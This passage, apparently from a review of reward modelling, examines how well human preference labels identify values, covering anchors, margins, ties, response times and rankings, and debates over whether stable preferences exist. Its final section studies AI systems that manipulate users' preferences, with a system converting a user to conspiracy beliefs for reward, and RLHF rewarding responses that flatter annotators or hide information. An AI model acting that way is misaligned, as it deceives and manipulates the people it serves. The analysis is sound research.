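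Unlimited data would have separated the two qualities, because they were never perfectly correlated. With the data available, a model that confused them did almost as well on the ordinary test as one that did not. The correlation in UltraFeedback itself is 0.63, so the problem is likely to arise in real training. To detect it, a developer would need to find test pairs where one response is more truthful and the other follows the instructions better.

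## Trials of richer feedback: what anchors, ties, strength and repeated judgments add

Better test pairs can separate truthfulness from instruction-following, but no comparison within a prompt can determine the prompt constant. People's choices between two responses also do not separate the value gap from the noise in their judgments. To learn either, developers have to ask annotators a different question or record more about how they answer. Researchers tried several ways to do this in 2025 and 2026. Each method assumes that something stays the same across prompts, people or occasions, and fails if that thing depends on the state.

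### Two fixed thresholds

The distributional reward models that Siththaranjan and colleagues tested give each response a mean value and a standard deviation. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that comparisons alone cannot determine these numbers. For example, if responses A and B have means of 2 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, people choose A 92% of the time. That percentage stays the same if all four numbers double or if both means shift by the same amount.

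The proposed solution is to ask two absolute questions about each response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. If these answers correspond to thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, the share of people who place a response above threshold k is

q_k = Φ((r − τ_k)/s),

where r is the mean, s is the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let z_k be the number for which Φ(z_k) = q_k. Then r − τ₁ = s · z₁ and r − τ₂ = s · z₂, so

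s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁.

With thresholds of 0 for "acceptable" and 2 for "excellent", a response that 84% of people call acceptable and 16% call excellent has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, which gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. These two shares are enough to estimate both, and comparisons only make the estimates more precise. The thresholds must not be so close that the two questions are nearly the same, or so extreme that almost everyone gives the same answer.

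In simulations with known values, the method recovered both the means and the standard deviations. The trial on real preference data used model scores in place of people's answers to the two questions. The researchers scored each response with Skywork, an existing reward model, or with a DeepSeek language model as judge, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. They then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, was 72.6% for a Bradley-Terry model, 78.3% for a model with means and standard deviations but no anchors, and between 80.7% and 83.1% with anchors. On another test, PPE-P, all the models scored between 60.4% and 61.3%. When the models were trained on HelpSteer2, anchors made little difference on RewardBench.

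Even the gains on MultiPref may not come from anchoring. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so the anchored models may have improved by copying a better reward model. Skywork's scores also don't reflect disagreement between people, which the standard deviation is supposed to measure. The *Poolwise* experiment is closer to a test of human anchors, because it used people's ratings of individual responses, which improved selection across prompts.

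The formula also assumes that people's values follow a normal distribution, which hidden context can easily violate. In the mole example, suppose the gardening answer is worth 1 to the 60% of users with a lawn mole and −2 to the rest, the dermatologist answer is worth −1 to the first group and 2 to the second, and each judgment has a standard deviation of 1. The true averages are −0.2 for the gardening answer and 0.2 for the dermatologist answer. With thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5, the formula estimates them as about 0.01 and −0.01, which reverses their order. With thresholds at −2 and 2, it estimates −0.44 and 0.44, so the order is right but the gap is more than twice the true one. Asking about many thresholds would trace out the whole distribution and make the normal assumption unnecessary.

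### When a threshold moves with the state

More thresholds would not help if their meaning changes between prompts. Suppose "acceptable" is worth 0 everywhere, but people expect more of an excellent medical answer than of an excellent birthday joke:

| | Birthday joke | Medical question |
|---|---|---|
| Share calling the response acceptable | 84% | 84% |
| Share calling it excellent | 16% | 16% |
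| True threshold for "excellent" | 2 | 4 |
| True mean and standard deviation | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Estimate if "excellent" is 2 on both prompts | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Comparisons would not reveal the mistake. If another medical response has a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, people choose the better response 76% of the time. The developer's estimates for the pair, 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1, also predict 76%. But the developer believes the gap between the means is 1 when it is really 2. The developer would therefore choose a language model whose jokes are better by 1.5 over one that gives the better medical response, even if users needed jokes and medical responses equally often.

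Here a single shifted threshold caused an error in the prompt scale. If both medical thresholds had moved up by 2 instead, the gaps would be right, but every medical response would appear 2 points worse than it is, which is an error in the prompt constant.

An anchor therefore plays the same role as the constant prize in Savage's theory. The observers who offered bets in dollars and in yen each needed to know that their currency was worth the same in every state, and a developer needs to know the same about "acceptable". Fitting a separate threshold to each prompt would avoid the false assumption that "acceptable" has a constant value, but would give up the common scale. A more concrete threshold, such as saving the user an hour of work, may make annotators more consistent, but an hour is worth more on some days than on others. The threshold can also shift with the annotator's state, since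 someone who has just read twenty terrible responses may find a mediocre one acceptable.

### Known margins and ties

Another approach keeps the comparison but asks whether one response is better by at least a certain amount. In the model of Khorasani and colleagues, if Δ is the value gap, m is a known margin and λ is the prompt scale, then

log-odds that A beats B by more than m = λ · (Δ − m).

Suppose 88% of people say A is better than B, and 73% say it is better by at least one point. The log-odds are 2 and 1, so λΔ = 2 and λ(Δ − 1) = 1. The only solution is λ = 1 and Δ = 2. Without the second question, λ = 0.5 and Δ = 4 would fit equally well.

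A single comparison with one margin m, however large, is not enough to separate the gap Δ from the scale λ. For any positive number a, replacing λ with λ/a and Δ with m + a(Δ − m) leaves the log-odds unchanged, because it divides the scale by a and multiplies the difference between the gap and the margin by a. Nothing else constrains the gap when there is only one pair.

Three responses can supply the constraint, because their value gaps cancel around a cycle. If the margin is one point for A over B, B over C, and A over C, then adding the log-odds for the first two pairs and subtracting those for the third leaves −λ. If the margin for A over C were two points, the margins would also cancel, and the result would be zero at any scale. Khorasani and colleagues prove the general rule that margins identify the scale unless each response can be given a number such that the margin for every pair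 equals the difference between its two responses' numbers.

Real datasets rarely meet this condition. Excluding comparisons of a response with itself, Khorasani and colleagues found that it held for 12 of 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3 and for none of 6,765 in HelpSteer2. They therefore fitted one network to predict the scale from features of the prompt, instead of estimating a separate scale for each prompt. Before fitting it, they trained five pilot models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and checked how far the pilots' score gaps on the remaining prompts exceeded the margins, which they took from annotators' ratings of preference strength.

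With a reward model as the judge, a language model trained with the learned scale beat one trained with ordinary direct preference optimisation 65.3% of the time on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts. A version with the same scale for every prompt won 56.6% of the time. However, Khorasani and colleagues show that, before they correct for length, their procedure can assign different scales to two prompts just because response lengths vary more on one of them.

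The method also assumes that "slightly better" means the same number of points on every prompt. An annotator might instead say "much better" when the difference is easy to see. The margin is then a multiple of the noise, and the log-odds become λΔ − m, so again only the product λΔ can be identified. In HelpSteer3, when the other annotators all favoured one response, a further annotator agreed 96.4% of the time if the others' average preference was weak and 100% of the time if it was strong. Strength labels are therefore informative, but as Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge, this result fits both interpretations of the labels.

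Ties provide a margin that nobody has to specify. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that people declare a tie unless one response seems better by more than some threshold c. Return to the medical question with a gap of 4 and a scale of 0.25, and the joke with a gap of 1 and a scale of 1. If people must choose, the better response wins 73% of the time on both. With a tie option and c = 1, the results differ:

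| | Medical question | Birthday joke |
|---|---|---|
| Better response wins | 68% | 50% |
| Tie | 10% | 38% |
| Worse response wins | 22% | 12% |

The log-odds of the two kinds of win add up to −2λc. If the threshold c is the same on both prompts, the developer can infer that the joke's scale is four times the medical prompt's, and hence that the medical gap is four times the joke's. But the medical results would also fit a gap of 1, a scale of 1 and a threshold of 0.25, which would mean that people were more reluctant to call two medical answers equal.

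Developers often throw this information away. Khorasani and colleagues removed ties before training, which cut HelpSteer2 by 22% and HelpSteer3 by 6%.

### Strength and response time

*ResponseRank* makes a weaker assumption about strength. It groups comparisons, for example by annotator, and ranks those in each group from the strongest preference to the weakest. Training then encourages larger score gaps for comparisons ranked higher. The strength signal only has to order gaps correctly within a group, so a fast annotator's response times need not mean the same as a slow one's. Because a group can contain many prompts, the rankings also link gaps on different prompts, which ordinary comparisons never do. In principle, enough comparisons between gaps fix values up to a zero point and a unit. But if every gap is between responses to the same prompt, each prompt keeps its own zero point.

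The researchers tested three signals on MultiPref, repeating training 30 times with different splits of the data. Using agreement between annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry model. Using annotators' labels of their preferences as clear or slight raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Response time performed poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices.

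Agreement between annotators is the most successful signal but the least useful for identification. It is another measure of how evenly a pair splits people, so it reflects λΔ, as the labels do. Annotators would agree equally often on the medical question and the joke, although one gap is four times the other. Agreement would also be low on the mole question, where many users have strong but opposite preferences. Agreement probably helps the method by making its estimate of the choice probabilities more precise.

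Labels alone cannot separate defaults, attention and value gaps, so a developer needs a measurement that depends on these three differently than labels do. Response time could in principle be one. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing illustrates this with people's response times and gaze during a perceptual task. Response time is harder to use with text, because annotators spend much of their time reading.

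Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. Someone comparing two options accumulates evidence until it reaches a boundary in favour of one of them. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the value gap, with random jitter along the way. If the boundaries are at ½ and −½ and the jitter has a standard size,

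Δ = ½ · (average choice)/(average time),

where a choice counts as 1 for one option and −1 for the other. With a gap of 1, people choose the better option 73% of the time, so the average choice is 0.46. The average time is 0.23, and the formula gives 1.

This replaces the assumption of equal noise with a similar one. If the value gap, the boundaries and the jitter all double, the choices and times stay the same. A developer therefore has to assume that either the boundaries or the jitter are the same on every prompt, and the formula assumes that both are. If people demand twice as much evidence before answering a medical question, the formula gives half the true value gap. Sun and colleagues absorb the boundary into each person's reward parameters, which works only if a person is equally cautious on every prompt.

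Their test on human data used 42 people's choices between pairs of snack options, each offering an even chance of one of two foods. A small language model, GPT-2, was given 16 choices from a group not included in its training data and predicted other choices. Adding response times raised its accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. With only four choices, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 60.5%. The model also received people's own ratings of the foods, and choosing between snacks required far less reading than comparing two chatbot responses.

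### Linked judgments from one person

When each annotator labels only one pair, we cannot tell whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer B to C. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that if each user provides a limited number of binary comparisons, these do not in general identify the mix of preferences in a population, even with infinitely many users. Rankings of three or more responses do identify it, even if they are incomplete.

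Suppose half of a population values responses A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half at −2, 0 and 2. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But if people rank all three under the standard model, 38% of the rankings are A, B, C and another 38% are C, B, A. In an indifferent population, each of these rankings would make up 17%.

This kind of result depends on restricting what preferences people can have. As we saw earlier, a population split between the rankings abcd and badc makes the same choices from every menu as one split between abdc and bacd. The two populations also produce the same rankings of any three of the four options. The standard ranking model also assumes that, for each type of person, the relative odds of choosing one response over another don't depend on what else is on the menu. A decoy could violate this assumption.

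A ranking also reflects a person's state when they made it. The rankings in the example could come from two types of people, or from one type who wants different things on different days. The algorithm from Chidambaram and colleagues estimates which type each annotator belongs to and trains a language model for each type. It then produces a single model that limits the largest regret of any type, meaning how far that type falls short of its best available result. If the types are moods, a user may belong to a different type tomorrow. Comparing regrets also requires a common scale, since a type whose choices are noisier will appear to have less at stake.

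Other methods collect enough choices to model each person separately. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, GPT-2 predicted 92.5% of choices for people like those in its training data but only 69.4% for a new type of person. Adding response times raised accuracy for the new type to 87.5% and slightly lowered it for the familiar types, to 90.5%.

They also prove that, without response times, a simplified transformer that averages a person's choices and applies one fixed linear transformation cannot adapt correctly to every new person, even with unlimited choices. They describe adaptation from binary labels as "fundamentally impossible", but this limit comes from the architecture rather than the information in the labels. Under their assumptions, ordinary logistic regression on enough varied choices by the same person would recover that person's reward parameters.

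*The Missing Coefficients* uses a person's choices to estimate how much weight they give each of a list of known qualities, then mixes specialised language models in the same proportions. After making 100 choices each, simulated personas preferred their personalised mix to an equal mix in 92% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories.

These personas were mostly language models with fixed written descriptions, and the researchers kept only choices that stayed the same when they reversed the order of the responses, which removed much of the instability that people show. Both this method and that of Sun and colleagues assign each person one set of weights. If someone wants detail in the morning and brevity in the evening, pooling the day's choices may give weights that suit neither time. Adapting from recent examples could help, because a model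 can treat a person in a new state like a new person, but it then needs several choices from that state.

### The missing data fields

Most of these methods need information that preference datasets do not record, or that developers discard before training:

| Method | Fields it needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Two thresholds | Several people's verdicts on each response by itself, using the same two thresholds | Absolute judgments, or more than one per response |
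| Known margins | Two margins for one pair, or a suitable cycle of pairs, on each prompt | More than one pair per prompt |
| Ties | A tie option | The ties, which developers often remove |
| Strength | A strength rating and an annotator identifier | A strength scale with the same meaning on every prompt |
| Response time | Time spent deciding, separate from time spent reading | The separation |
| Rankings of three | The whole ranking by each person | The links between pairs, once developers split the ranking |
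| Personal models | An annotator identifier, many judgments per person and the time of each | Enough judgments from one person in one state |

MultiPref comes closer than most datasets to allowing a check for state dependence, with annotator identifiers, strength ratings, response times and four judgments per pair. A developer would also need a record of the annotator's state and the same person's judgments of the same response in different states. For example, annotators could judge at the start of a shift, and again at the end, whether a response is acceptable. If their answers changed, the developer would know that either the value of the response or the meaning of "acceptable" had changed, but not which.

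## Arguments over whether there are stable values to recover

Suppose an annotator prefers a detailed answer at the start of a shift and a short one at the end. They may have valued the detailed answer more throughout but stopped reading carefully. They may have wanted something different by the end, or had no view about either answer until someone asked for one. Anchors, repeats and timestamps help to measure a value only if one exists. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and some argue that preferences are the wrong thing for a reward model to learn.

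### Stable preferences, with errors

One long-standing view is that people have settled preferences and sometimes make mistakes in acting on them. On this view, the evening labels are errors, and a developer should correct for them. That requires telling errors from preferences, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* cannot be done from behaviour alone.

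"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R), which is what the person does in each situation. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows the whole policy.

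Imagine that the annotator picks accurate answers in the morning and long ones in the evening. At least five accounts fit every label:

| Account | What the annotator wants | How they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | Accuracy | Well in the morning, by length in the evening |
| Fully rational | Accuracy in the morning, length in the evening | Always pick what they want |
| Perfectly mistaken | Inaccuracy in the morning, brevity in the evening | Always pick what they don't want |
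| Habit | Nothing | Follow a fixed routine |
| Reversed | Inaccuracy | Pick what they don't want in the morning, by length in the evening |

Scientists often prefer the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner p and the reward function R together. For any account that fits the policy, one short instruction, "apply p to R", produces that policy, so the policy is never much more complex than the account. Another short instruction turns the policy into the rational, mistaken or habit account, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Those three are therefore always among the simplest accounts. The reversed account only adds a minus sign to each part of the biased one, so it is about equally simple.

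Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account is more complex than these because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The case against simplicity holds even without this conjecture. If the biased account were the simplest, the reversed one would still be nearly as simple, and a chatbot that relied on the reversed account would aim for inaccuracy.

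The observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as choosing sensibly. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. One such assumption, built into the Bradley-Terry model, is that people pick the better response more often than the worse one. This rules out the mistaken and reversed accounts, but under it the evening taste for length still counts as a value. A developer could instead plant errors in some responses, measure how often evening annotators miss them, and assume that these annotators miss other errors at the same rate.

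*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) favours resource rationality, the assumption that people make good use of limited time and attention. A model built on this assumption could attribute the evening labels to skimming, and would give more weight to choices that people made after longer thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this may avoid the identification problem. Time is also an imperfect guide to careful judgment, since longer reading went with less agreement between annotators in preference data.

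### Choices that survive a change of frame

Some economists try to avoid deciding which choices are mistakes. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, define a frame as observable information that affects a choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of candidates on a ballot. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use a similar idea to judge what is better for a person. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. They call this unambiguous choice, and they treat it as a guide in its own right, without making any claim about a preference behind it.

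This ranking has no cycles. If it put A above B, B above C and C above A, the person could never choose anything from a menu of all three, because each option would have a better one available. But the person has to choose something. The argument depends on a menu of more than two options, so it doesn't apply to pairwise labels. A ranking based only on pairs can order more options, but Salant and Rubinstein need a further condition to rule out cycles.

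It isn't always obvious what counts as a frame. If each option's description included everything about the situation, no two choices would ever conflict. But each option would then appear in only one choice, which would be no guide to any other, much as with Savage's redescribed consequences. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would stay the same if someone else decided on the person's behalf. A tired user would still be tired, so the user's tiredness is a state that affects what is good for them, which is how Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger. An annotator's tiredness is a frame, because a rested colleague could take over.

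In an invented example, response A is detailed and correct, B is short and correct, and C is short with a small error. Annotators rank them A, B, C at the start of a shift and B, C, A at the end.

| Pair | Start of shift | End of shift | Unambiguous ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | None |
| A and C | A | C | None |
| B and C | B | B | B above C |

No set of scores can represent only the rankings on which the frames agree. B has to score above C, so any score for A must be above C's, below B's, or both, and each possibility ranks a pair on which the frames disagree.

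A developer could train only on the pairs on which all frames agree, but the network would still give A a score, and those pairs would not determine it. The share of such pairs also shrinks as the number of frames grows. If each frame independently reverses 10% of pairs, two frames agree on 82% of them and ten frames agree on only 35%. Noise is an even bigger problem, because under the Bradley-Terry model every response has some chance of winning. There is then no response that people *never* choose, so the unambiguous ranking is empty, and the developer would have to use the majority choice in each frame instead.

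Bernheim and Rangel accept that inconsistency across all conceivable situations "might render choice essentially useless as a normative guide". They let analysts discard situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser, but an analyst who does this is again deciding which choices are mistakes.

Even when a labeler makes the same choice in every frame, that choice may not reflect value alone. Suppose a labeler reads partway down a list of responses and picks the best of those they read. The frame is how far they read. They choose response A over B in every frame only if A is both better and higher on the list. If A is better but lower, they sometimes stop before reaching it. A second labeler whose tastes matched the list order, and who read the responses in the order of the first labeler's tastes, would produce the same ranking. Salant and Rubinstein conclude that such a ranking mixes preferences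 with the procedure for choosing.

In a 2020 article on framing effects, the economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck focus on people whose choices don't depend on the framing. Suppose each annotator judges a pair of responses once, and a random half see A first while the others see B first. A wins 70% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. If nobody avoids a response because it comes first, then 40% of annotators would choose A in either order, 30% would choose B in either order, and 30% would choose whichever comes first. Among the consistent annotators, 40 out of 70, or 57%, prefer A.

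The choices of people who follow the order don't show whether they prefer A, so the share of the whole population that prefers A could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. If they resemble the consistent people, the share is again 57%. But the two groups may want different things, as the more and less consistent raters in PluriHarms perhaps did.

### Preferences made by the question

People who follow the order may have no preference for anyone to recover. Paul Slovic, co-author of the experiments on choosing and pricing bets, argued in 1995 that people build preferences when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant. Ghafouri and colleagues also draw on a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which people's answers to some political questions had little relation to their answers months earlier. They sort annotators' responses into four kinds:

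| Kind | What it is | Two ratings by one person of the same text in PRISM | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | An answer from someone with no preference | 10 and 100 for a stock greeting | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
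| Measurement artefact | A failure of the task or the instructions | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps still forming | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | Train on it and represent disagreement |

They classified 44 repeated ratings, 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. They had selected these ratings for inconsistency, so the counts don't indicate how common genuine preferences are. They distinguished non-attitudes from constructed preferences by whether they thought the text gave anyone a reason to prefer something, so their finding that every inconsistent rating of generic text was a non-attitude follows largely from the definition.

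The distinctions can still matter for training. Suppose three annotators each choose response A over B 75% of the time. Ana has a stable preference for A but sometimes chooses B by mistake. Ben is torn between A's accuracy and B's warmth, and usually thinks of accuracy first. Cal has no view and always picks the response on the left, where A appeared 75% of the time. A reward model would learn a score gap of 1.1 from any one annotator's choices. But if the developer always put A on the right, Cal would never choose it, and a question that mentioned warmth might change Ben's answers.

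One objection is that a richer noise model, with extra terms for annotators and items, could handle all this. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a single noise model would blur the difference between labels that carry no information about values and labels that are informative under a particular framing. The objection is stronger when developers know what is influencing the labels. For example, they can estimate Cal's habit by randomising the position of responses, and then subtract it. The objection is weaker when nobody knows which feature of the question to vary.

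Ghafouri and colleagues mainly propose checking whether labels are consistent over time, across wordings and across orders of presentation. Labels can pass these checks without measuring the intended value. They acknowledge that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can pass, even if the developer meant something else. Someone who always picks the longer response can also pass.

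People can also have stable values without giving consistent answers. Someone who wants detail at their desk and brevity on the train would fail a repeat test that ignored where they were, because their values are state-dependent. Other people have values they cannot put on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. A person could care about both freedom and security all their life and still answer differently each time they were asked.

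They suggest modelling such decisions in stages. People evaluate the options by each of their values, combine the evaluations in a way that depends on the context, and then decide. Suppose an annotator rates response A 8 for accuracy and 2 for warmth, and response B 5 and 7. If accuracy has 70% of the weight, A wins by 6.2 to 5.6, but with equal weights B wins by 6 to 5. The preference reverses although the ratings stay the same, and a developer who collected separate ratings for accuracy and warmth could detect this. So even if people construct their overall preferences on the spot, some of the evaluations behind them may be stable enough to measure.

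### Whether preference is the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether annotators are reporting preferences. A judge at a dog show can rank poodles without wanting one. Similarly, an annotator who says which response follows the instructions better is judging how good each one is as a response of that kind. On this view, RLHF already trains models to meet the standards of a role, although developers describe it as learning preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose doing this deliberately, using standards for a good assistant that everyone with a stake in them negotiates and agrees on. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what a user values and wouldn't pretend to know which option is best when the choice is hard.

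Judging labels against a shared standard makes it easier to call the evening labels errors, since a tired annotator can misapply the standard even if tiredness has changed what they want. But people have to agree on the standard first, and "helpful" has several meanings. The standard also adds no information to the labels, so comparisons between two responses to one prompt still leave the prompt constant and the prompt scale undetermined.

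The philosopher Steve Coyne separates three roles that annotators might have. As Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, explains, they can extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, provide evidence about something, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Evidence can concern either facts or the views of a community. These roles call for different checks on the labels, and they also imply different things for the data to identify:

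| Role | Check that suits it, according to Coyne | What the data would have to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Agreement with the designers' own labels | The designers' ranking |
| Evidence about facts | Agreement between annotators | Annotators' beliefs, separate from what they have at stake |
| Evidence about a community's views | Neither of these | How views are distributed in the community |
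| Authority | Neither of these | The votes of a representative group, under a fair rule |

Extension is the least demanding, because a developer can ask the designers anything, including for ratings on one scale across all prompts. InstructGPT's developers openly took this approach, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". Mr Smith's problem returns when comparisons are used as evidence about facts, because the developer wants only an annotator's belief about, for example, a drug dose, but the annotator's choice may also reflect their dread of a mistake. A pooled majority isn't enough to capture a community's views, since it can hide groups that want opposite things.

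Appealing to voters' authority does not entirely avoid the problem of identification. A vote then counts because of who cast it, whether or not that person has a stable utility, but the result still depends on what people vote on. In the earlier colour simulation, for example, adding green changed the winner. If rewording a question changes the votes, someone also has to decide which wording produced the authoritative result.

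Coyne recommends collecting labels separately for different qualities. Designers could decide a chatbot's tone, community views could determine what is offensive, and a representative group could decide how to handle political controversies. Current instructions often leave unclear whose standards labelers should apply. InstructGPT's labelers had to ensure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which they could have read as a request for company policy, their own opinion or the community's. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why annotators often disagree. If so, each labeler's reading of the task is another hidden context that the reward model averages over.

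### When the system changes the preferences

A chatbot can also influence what its users want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving a person a separate reward function for each cognitive state and letting the system move the person between states. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and rates seeing them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at +100. Doing nothing earns 0. Showing him conspiracy theories three times earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if each showing is scored by the rating he holds at the time, so a system that maximises the total will convert him.

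Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no course of action is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. A developer could identify both of Bob's reward functions exactly, including their constants and scales, and still not know which one should count. The same numbers could apply to a student who hates music lessons until a good teacher changes their mind, and most people would approve of that change.

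Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each:

| Whose evaluation counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Permits any manipulation that the person ends up approving of |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on them, and can still reward unwanted influence |
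| The person's at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | May permit almost nothing |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | Can still reward clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One privileged set of preferences | Someone has to choose the set |
| Every possible version of the person, all of whom must find the result no worse than inaction | May permit only inaction |

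They liken standard RLHF for language models to the objective that uses the person's evaluation at the end, because annotators judge a response after reading it. A response that wins approval by flattering the annotator or hiding information then counts as a success. A single response may have little effect on what someone wants, but an assistant they use every day has many more chances to change it.

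The requirement that every version of the person agree resembles Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice and has the same weakness, since only doing nothing meets it in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant would let a person's values grow and change without manipulating them. That still requires a way to tell legitimate influence from manipulation. Bob's labels can't be used to draw that distinction, because he would reject the conspiracy theories before seeing them and approve of them afterwards.
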